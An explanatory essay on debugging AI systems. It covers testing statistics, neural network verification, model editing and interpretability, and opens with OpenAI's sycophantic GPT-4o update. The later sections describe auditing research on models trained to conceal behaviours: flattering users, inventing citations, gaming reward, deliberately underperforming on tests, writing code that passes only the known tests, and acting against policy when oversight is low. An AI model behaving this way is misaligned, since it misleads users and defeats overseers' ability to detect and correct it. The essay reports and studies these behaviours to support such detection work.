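In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please the user. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks:

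| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including the tests of behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

An OpenAI update had good results, but a few testers had a vague sense that something was wrong. OpenAI decided to release the update and later called this the wrong decision.

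The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

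OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The case partly supports the argument for retraining. OpenAI noticed the fault, limited the damage and found a plausible cause in the rewards. Its account doesn't mention anyone examining the weights. But restoring an old version doesn't repair the new one, and it also removes the improvements the update was meant to bring. The fault also became clear only after the release, when, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

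A test for sycophancy might well have caught the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time but added such a test to its release process only after the rollback. It also decided that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when the measurements looked good. But it accepted that its tests would never catch everything, and a new test helps only with a fault that somebody has already thought of.

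### How much testing is enough

Even a perfect set of test results leaves some doubt, and the amount is easy to calculate. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets in real use, and engineers test it on n cases drawn independently from that use. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

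(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the tests would have had more than a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
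| 2,400 | 0.12% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

It takes about three million tests without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million cases. With 10,000 tests, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-million fault even once is about 1%. Yet if 500 million people each asked the system one question a week, that fault would cause about 500 failures a week.

The bound also holds only for the kinds of cases that the engineers sampled. Dubiński and colleagues collected 2,400 answers for each type of prompt (100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three models). If none of the answers to the plain questions had been misaligned, the formula would have given a bound of about 0.12%. That bound would not have applied to requests for Python strings or, strictly, to any questions except those eight. A test has to use prompts in the proportions in which people send them,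 and those proportions change as people find new uses for a model.

None of this is specific to neural networks, because the calculation doesn't depend on what is inside the system. Even if the experts who checked 50 of XCON's configurations in 1979 had found no mistakes, they could only have concluded that the program probably failed on fewer than about 6% of orders.

Test results also apply only to the version tested, so in principle engineers have to repeat the tests after every repair. A programmer who changes one rule can sometimes skip most of them by reading the rule base and showing that the change can't affect those cases. Retraining a neural network may change any of its weights, and engineers usually can't rule out effects on the old cases this way.

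### Proving that a network never fails

Formal verification avoids sampling by proving that a system has a property for every input in some range. It uses the network's weights, but a program analyzes them and nobody has to know what any weight means. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which a verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and tries to show that no allowed input leads to an unsafe output.

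The hand-designed exclusive-or network described earlier is small enough to verify by hand. Its equations are

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ should be 1 and 0, but each may be wrong by up to 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.1. We want to prove that the output y is always at least 0.8. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many possible inputs.

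A quick method is to calculate a range for each unit. The sum of the inputs lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so h₁ does too, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.1. The lowest value of y that these ranges allow is 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7, which is too low for a proof. But h₁ can't be 0.9 while h₂ is 0.1, because h₁ is 0.9 only when the inputs add up to 0.9, and h₂ is then 0.

We can fix this by treating the cases where h₂ is off and on separately. If the inputs add up to 1 or less, h₂ is 0 and y equals their sum, so y is at least 0.9. If they add up to more than 1, y equals 2 minus their sum, so y is again at least 0.9. This proves the property for every allowed input. The best current verifiers also combine ranges with splitting into cases, but they use much more sophisticated methods to calculate the ranges.

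Verification is hard because each ReLU that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can usually rule out most cases without checking them individually, but probably no method is always fast. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* credits Guy Katz and colleagues with showing in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

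Verifying a network can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle, because a network can encode one. Suppose the puzzle is to find values of A, B, C and other variables, each 0 or 1, that satisfy a long list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". This condition fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1. The unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. With one such unit for each condition, and some extra units to reject inputs other than 0 and 1, the outputs add up to the number of broken conditions. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether any input makes this total 0 could solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

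For ReLU networks and simple properties like the one above, the problem is NP-complete, because it is NP-hard and a computer can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network on it. This result is no reason to prefer a rule base to a neural network, because rules can encode the same puzzles. The condition above becomes "IF A is off AND B is off AND C is on, THEN report a broken condition", and deciding whether any input avoids all such reports is just as hard.

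Verifiers often do much better in practice than the worst case suggests. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of an annual contest between verifiers. One set of problems involved 45 small networks of 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Three verifiers settled all 186 questions about these networks, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample is a specific input on which the network fails, so engineers can add it to the training data, retrain the network and test it again.

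The largest network in the contest was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties that the organisers set for this network. Each property stated that small changes to certain pixels of a particular image, or in some cases to all of them, would not change the network's answer. These proofs don't show that the network classifies other images correctly.

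Transformers are harder to verify. The contest's image transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The winning verifier proved 123 of the 200 properties set for them. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the problem set's designers warned that these problems might not reveal a verifier's mistakes.

Ladner and colleagues found that eight of the 13 verifiers, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network may behave slightly differently when it runs than the proof assumes.

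One group of problems used two small networks that classify sentences, one of which recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The property to be proved is that the small network gives the right answer for every list within a certain range, which includes the lists for reworded versions of the sentence. The winner proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. But a counterexample may be a list that no real sentence produces, and the proofs don't cover the language model that produces the lists.

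The number of possible inputs is a further obstacle to verifying a whole language model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that this number grows exponentially with the length of the text, and that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A practical verifier would need a set of inputs with enough structure to check many of them at once.

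A proof would also need an exact definition of failure. For a collision-avoidance network, engineers can state which turn it must not recommend when another aircraft is in a certain position. To prove that the GPT-4o update was not sycophantic, OpenAI would have had to specify every sycophantic answer to every possible message.

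## Whether one fault can be repaired without causing others

Whether engineers need to understand a network's weights depends partly on whether they can fix one fault without causing others. Ordinary retraining is a poor test of this because it can change every weight at once. Model editing is a better test because engineers directly change chosen weights to alter a single fact, then check what else has changed.

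### Correcting one answer while protecting another

The linear unit described earlier had weights (1, 0.5) and output 1 for both p = (1, 0) and q = (0.6, 0.8). The correct output for p was −1. Moving the weights along p fixed that output but also changed the output for q from 1 to −0.2.

An engineer who knows that q matters can avoid this by moving the weights only at right angles to q. To find that direction, subtract from p the part that lies along q. Since q has length 1 and p · q is 0.6, this leaves

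u = p − 0.6q = (0.64, −0.48)

A change along u can't affect q, because u · q is 0. The output for p has to change by −2, and p · u is 0.64, so the change in the weights is

Δw = −2u / 0.64 = (−2, 1.5)

This gives the weights (−1, 2) mentioned earlier, which correct p and leave the output for q at 1.

This protection requires a larger change, with length 2.5 instead of 2. The more alike p and q are, the larger the change must be. If the cosine between them were 0.99, its length would be about 14. Larger changes also tend to have more effect on unprotected inputs, such as (0, 1).

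The engineer could try to protect (0, 1) as well, but no direction in two dimensions is at right angles to both q and (0, 1), so p could not then be corrected. In a unit with n inputs, the engineer can protect at most n − 1 independent directions and still change the weights. The method therefore works only if the engineer can list the inputs that matter and protecting them still allows a change that corrects the fault.

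### Changing a fact in a language model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied a similar idea to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model normally, added random noise to the words "Space Needle" so that it no longer produced the answer, and then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Over 1,000 facts, this procedure, called causal tracing, pointed to the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name.

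Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats part of one such layer as a memory. A list of activations k, the key, represents the subject. The weights W turn it into another list, the value v = Wk, which carries facts about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes the weights so that the Space Needle's key k* produces it:

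Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C = KKᵀ summarises the keys K from a sample of Wikipedia text. If C were the identity matrix, the change would be the simple correction that spoiled the answer for q. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the change away from directions common among other keys.

In the two-input example, suppose the sample contains nine copies of q and one each of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The formula then gives weights of about (−1, 1.78) and an output for q of 0.82. This is much better than −0.2, but the formula protects q only partly because it weighs q against the other keys.

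Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts from their CounterFact dataset, editing one fact at a time. The edited model nearly always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and did so for 96% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40%. When they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, ROME left the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, unchanged, while two other methods changed his to medicine too.

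A single edit can stay fairly local, but ROME edits only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Someone who changes what the model says about the Space Needle needs a second edit to change what it says about Seattle's iconic landmark.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

The expert who found the gap in MYCIN's rules also knew where to repair it. ROME's design relies on a similar assumption, that the layers where causal tracing finds a fact are the ones to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew. For each fact, the paper measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer and how well ROME worked when it edited that layer.

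The tracing results were almost unrelated to ROME's success in editing facts. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Some layers are good places to edit, whatever the fact. Tracing was hardly more useful when the researchers tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it.

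Hase and colleagues suggest that a model accumulates information over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, an edit can work without removing the original fact, and finding a fault in a network may not show an engineer how to fix it. However, the experiments covered short factual prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters. Tracing had also helped earlier researchers choose which kind of component to edit and at which word.

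### Protecting everything else

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tried to protect other facts completely, as in the example with q. It collected the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and looked for changes Δ that would have no effect on any of them, so that ΔK₀ = 0. Such changes lie in the null space of K₀.

To find it, they calculated the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are directions at right angles to each other, each with a number (its eigenvalue) for how strongly the keys point that way. They kept the directions with eigenvalues of almost zero as the columns of a matrix Û, and formed P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a change by P removes every part of it that lies outside those directions. The edit is then

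Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of the facts to change, and R is the difference between the values those keys should produce and those they produce now. Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which get weaker protection, and the identity matrix I keeps the change from becoming too large. If q is the only protected key, P turns p into (0.64, −0.48), the same direction as before.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than in the mathematics. The 100,000 keys rarely leave any direction completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treated eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero. And the method protects only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample.

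After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B using the projection, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, an extension of ROME that can change many facts at once. But the share of cases in which it gave the right answer about similar subjects the higher probability fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The projection did less damage than MEMIT, which lowered that share to 51.6%, but it didn't keep the damage close to zero.

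### How much the test scores mean

Many of these scores come from easy tests. CounterFact's main measure is only whether the new answer is more likely than the old one, so a model can pass without ever giving the new answer.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the usual tests of model editing with ordinary question answering. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat to correct its wrong answers, one at a time. Earlier work had reported success rates of about 96%, but when the edited model had to answer by itself, the six methods averaged 38.5%, with a range of 1% to 61%.

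Two features of the usual tests accounted for most of the difference. The tests fed the model the correct earlier words as it produced its answer, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. A model left to finish by itself might correctly name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then repeat the name over and over. For ROME on Llama 3 8B, letting the model stop by itself lowered the success rate from 78% to 56%.

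Single edits had only minor effects on unrelated questions, so the main problem was that the repairs often failed. But when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate fell to about 9%. The best method, a form of fine-tuning, had a success rate of 40.5%, but the models it edited kept only 0.4% to 20% of their answers to unrelated questions.

### Thousands of repairs

A model in long use would need many corrections. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", confirmed the main results for 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. Their CounterFact scores for two models were:

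| Edits | Llama 3 8B: new answer preferred | Llama 3 8B: similar subjects right | GPT-J: new answer preferred | GPT-J: similar subjects right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

Each test compares two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up by about 5,000 edits, much as two protected inputs used up the room in the small example. That doesn't easily explain why GPT-J recovered, and they leave open whether the recovery is real or comes from a flaw in the evaluation. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are built differently. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had dropped from about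 0.6 to 0.1.

Far fewer edits can cause problems. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports that a method designed for repeated edits to the same subject scored 67.3% on Llama 3.1 8B after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40.

Researchers have proposed different reasons for the damage. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link a model's general abilities to the dominant directions of its weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. In tests of up to 20,000 edits, protecting those directions preserved much more of those abilities.

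Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, look instead at directions in which a layer's activations normally hardly vary. Even a small edit can far exceed the usual variation there, which may disrupt later layers. For ROME, success fell as this relative change grew, with a correlation of −0.86. They found no significant relationship for AlphaEdit, so relative change can't be the whole explanation, and they present their theory as a hypothesis.

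The newest results suggest that much of the collapse is avoidable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe editing as a compromise between two errors:

λ₁|(W₀ + Δ)K₁ − V₁|² + λ₂|(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀|²

The first term measures how far the edited facts are from their new values V₁, and the second measures how far the preserved facts have moved from their old values V₀. The solution approaches an exact edit like ROME's as λ₁ grows without limit, and a protected edit like AlphaEdit's as λ₂ grows without limit.

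Existing methods calculate each change from weights that earlier edits have already altered. Liu and colleagues showed that the size of the weights can then grow in proportion to the number of edits, or with its logarithm if the method protects earlier edits as AlphaEdit does. Their method keeps the original weights W₀ and a running summary of every key edited so far, so that each step gives the same result as making all the edits at once, and the growth has a fixed limit. The results match exactly only if edits to one layer don't change the keys that later layers receive. This approach resembles retraining on old and new examples together.

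With this method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3% of facts after 10,000 separate edits, and its MMLU score was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000. So thousands of repairs need not ruin a model. It is less clear that the repairs stay local, because the model gave the new answer to only 49% of rephrased questions and scored 8.8% for leaving similar subjects unchanged. The latter score was already down to 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so the later edits did little further damage, but both figures are far too low to show that the repairs were precise.

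### Repairs that engineers can check exactly

In small networks, engineers can check a repair with the kind of proof described earlier. A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, which means its inputs divide into regions with straight edges, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input. The lowest and highest outputs in each region are at its corners.

The hand-designed exclusive-or network, with output y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂), shows how this helps. In the square of inputs used in the earlier proof, the first input is between 0.9 and 1 and the second is between 0 and 0.1. h₂ becomes active where the inputs add up to more than 1, and the line where they equal 1 cuts the square into two triangles. The outputs at the square's four corners are 0.9, 1, 1 and 0.9. An engineer who wants the output to be at least 0.95 everywhere in the square can raise the weight on h₁ from 1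 to 1.06. The lowest output at any corner is then 0.954, which proves that the repair works.

The repair has caused a new fault outside the square. When both inputs are fully on, the output is now 2 × 1.06 − 2 = 0.12 instead of 0. An engineer who had listed that input as protected could also change the weight on h₂ from −2 to −2.12. The output there would return to 0, and the lowest output at the square's corners would still be 0.954.

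Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, applied this principle to a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. When another aircraft was behind and to the left, the network sometimes recommended a weak left turn, towards it. Their specification listed the regions where the advice should change and where it should stay the same. They converted the network into an equivalent form that let them state the whole problem in terms of a finite set of points, much like the corners above.

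A general-purpose solver was too slow, so the researchers developed an algorithm that finds the best change to a single weight and applied it repeatedly. The patches worked well, and patches for one region sometimes improved the network's advice in others. But changing one weight at a time may miss the best overall repair. The method also covered only two-dimensional slices of the possible inputs, and it requires someone to specify which regions must stay the same.

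### Facts that should change together

A good repair sometimes has to change other answers. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a set of 5,000 edits to test this. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also identify Prince as the brother's sibling, and list the brother when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should still list Prince's other siblings and give the same answer for his mother.

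The three editing methods that Cohen and colleagues tried could usually change a fact but often failed to change what follows from it. Models did worst on questions that combine two facts, as *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes. Cohen and colleagues got the best results by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt.

Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern with SCR, a method that stores corrections as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. These are their results for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after a sequence of edits:

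| Method | Edited facts | Unrelated facts | Consequences of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 3% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46% | 8% | 7.6% |
| SCR | 90% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

A weight edit could make this model begin with the new answer, but as the model reasoned further, it often returned to the old fact or invented an explanation to reconcile the two.

SCR's success supports the case for symbols, because SCR keeps each correction as a separate sentence that a person can read, change or delete. This is close to what McCarthy wanted from an intelligent program. But SCR also slows the model, which has to look up the corrections and read a longer prompt, and it leaves the fault in the weights.

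### What a logical system has to give up

Symbol systems also have trouble with consequences. Suppose a program holds two beliefs:

- Every train from platform 4 goes to Leeds.
- The 9:15 leaves from platform 4.

Suppose a program concludes from two beliefs that the 9:15 goes to Leeds, but then learns that it goes to York. The program has to give up one of those beliefs, because if it deleted only the conclusion, it would derive it again. Logic doesn't determine which belief to give up.

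Philosophers call this problem belief revision. The best-known account is the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) says that such theories recommend giving up the beliefs that explain and inform the least, but that philosophers have not agreed on how to decide which those are. Truth maintenance systems, which AI researchers developed from the late 1970s, record the reasons for each conclusion, so that a program can withdraw everything that depended on a belief it has given up. Someone still has to supply a way of choosing which belief to give up.

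Model editing has the same difficulty. If a model is edited to say that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and there is no agreed answer to test the model against. Hase and colleagues therefore trained a language model on artificial sentences about facts from a database, and used the same data to calculate how an ideal reasoner would revise its beliefs. After an edit, the model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the ideal ones, so unclear questions do not fully explain why edited models fail on the consequences of an edit.

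*ChainEdit* (2025) uses "ripple effects" both for consequences that should follow from an edit and for unintended damage, but the two have different causes. One way to separate them is to ask whether an ideal reasoner who learned the new fact would also change the other answer. If the program drops its belief about platform 4, it should become less confident about where other trains from that platform go. Any system that draws conclusions has to handle such consequences, whether it uses rules or weights. But if correcting the destination of the 9:15 changes a network's answers about Robert Millikan, the change is interference rather than belief revision, and it happens because the two facts share weights.

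Rules can also affect each other by accident, as they did in XCON, but not through shared weights. They have an advantage when one correction should change several conclusions. MYCIN worked out its conclusions anew for each patient, so one new rule corrected three mistakes without anyone having to list them. A language model may store a fact and its consequences separately, in which case an engineer has to find and edit each one.

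## Whether looking inside a system helps people find its faults

The expert who used TEIRESIAS found MYCIN's missing rule by following a record of the program's reasoning. But this was only a demonstration, and no second expert tried to find the fault without the record for comparison. Later experiments made this kind of comparison, first with simple readable models and then with neural networks.

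### Readable models and large mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can read the model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses before each one.

Participants estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others got the same predictions without the weights. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

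One apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high, because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. The researchers measured how far people's own estimates differed from that price.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Did people who saw the weights correct the mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Yes |
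| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates, and they were worse at correcting its large mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people who saw the weights had too much to look at, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. This would explain why the warning helped. People may also have stuck too closely to the high price they had just worked out from the weights.

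However, correcting one price is different from debugging a model. The participants were members of the public, and nobody asked them to find out why the price was wrong or to change a weight. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closer to debugging when they designed the experiment. They could see from the weights, which distracted participants, that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they picked apartments that would expose this. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

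### Heat maps of image classifiers

A large network has too many weights for a person to examine, so researchers developed methods that summarise what influenced a particular answer. The most common kind, feature attribution, gives each pixel of an image a score and displays the scores as a heat map. In the simplest version, the score is the gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if the pixel changed slightly.

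In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers to test whether these maps help with debugging. In one test they pasted every bird in the training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown only the backgrounds, the resulting network classified sky as bird and bamboo as dog with 97% accuracy. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), they planted subtler clues in medical images and dog photographs, and considered a user who doesn't know which clue to look for.

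| Year | Planted fault | What the heat maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The background gave away the answer | They highlighted the background |
| 2020 | A tenth of the training labels were wrong | They looked much the same as with correct labels |
| 2020 | Some of the weights had gone back to random values | With several methods, they hardly changed |
| 2022 | A hospital tag or a striped pattern gave away the answer | They highlighted it in images that contained it, but gave little warning in images without it |
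| 2022 | A blurred background gave away the answer | They didn't reliably show it |

The maps also raised false alarms. They often highlighted the hospital tag even when the network ignored it.

Both papers included a study of people. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers and rated whether a company should sell a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They clearly rejected the network trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its answers were wrong. They were less sure about the network that relied on backgrounds. Its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, even though most noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image.

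The 2022 study had 200 participants and told only some of them what clues the network might be using. Nobody in the uninformed groups conclusively rejected a faulty network, whichever explanation they saw. In the informed groups, only people using a method called TCAV conclusively rejected one. TCAV measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept the user has chosen, so it helps people check a suspicion but is less useful to someone who doesn't have one yet.

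Other explanations have worked better. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Matthew Olson and colleagues with a program that played Space Invaders but couldn't see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% when they saw altered versions of the game's screen and how the program reacted to them.

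### Language models with hidden behaviours

Heat maps are less suited to language models, whose faults may be tendencies that appear only in some conversations. Researchers therefore began to hold auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and others try to find it. In the best-known game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model had learned to pursue high scores in ways its designers did not intend, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered this hidden objective. In another game, teams that could only question the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

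One game with four teams can't show how much each tool contributes, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents that described the behaviour, then trained all of them not to disclose it.

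The agent could always chat with the model, and it usually got one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text instead of chatting | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
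| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three successful tools don't look inside the model. They also needed another AI model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools worked no better than ordinary chat.

Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders, which list the features active inside a model, gave little benefit overall but clearly helped on one model, which was sceptical of laws to regulate AI. The agent named this behaviour in one of 16 attempts without them and in eight with them. The tools that supplied the first words of an answer or continued raw text did better, with 15 successes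 each.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful evidence often failed to lead the investigating agent to the right answer. One model cheated at programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also wasted time on false leads when a tool made the model report faults it didn't have.

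A better tool can change these results considerably. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an improved way to push a model's activations towards honesty. On the two groups of models that had learned from documents, it raised the success rate from 42–44% to 83–91%, while the original honesty tool reached only 35–39%. So the poor result for honesty steering in AuditBench came from one version of the tool. But having the same models continue raw text had reached 83–87%, so the improved tool did about as well as the best method that doesn't look inside.

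### Recovering a known rule from a network

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to comparing rules with networks. They trained 720 small language models to follow random decision trees. Each model saw ten facts about a case and answered yes or no, but its tree used only one to four of those facts. For example, a model might break a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

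AI agents then saw ten of a model's answers, worked out a rule and used it to predict the model's other answers. Some also had the results of an internal tool. The researchers trained the models differently in how to explain themselves, because an internal tool isn't much use if the model will describe its rule when asked. When the models gave honest explanations, agents that read them correctly predicted 81.8% of the answers, more than with any internal tool.

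When the models had no training in explaining themselves, gradient-based methods helped a little. Relevance patching, a refinement of the gradient method, worked best among them. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing made no reliable difference.

| Facts in the rule | Accuracy from ten answers alone | With relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% |
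| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The researchers kept only models that followed their trees more than 95% of the time, so anyone who could read the tree should have been able to predict nearly every answer, even with four facts. Four facts need only 15 yes-or-no tests, which fit easily on one page. This is a large advantage for the written rule, although the agents only had to predict answers, not repair anything.

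Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. A model has to represent all ten facts to read the question, so a tool that lists what the model represents may show "logging" whether or not the rule uses it. Gradients measure whether changing a fact would change the answer. In one set of models, whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2% of the variation in scores from tools that weren't based on gradients.

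These models were small, and the agents could not choose which ten cases they saw. An engineer who can test one change at a time may learn a simple rule quickly without looking inside the model.

### Faults that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this approach to explain odd behaviour that had arisen in ordinary training. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was prompted to explain a short piece of code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's output gave the range as 2 to 9.

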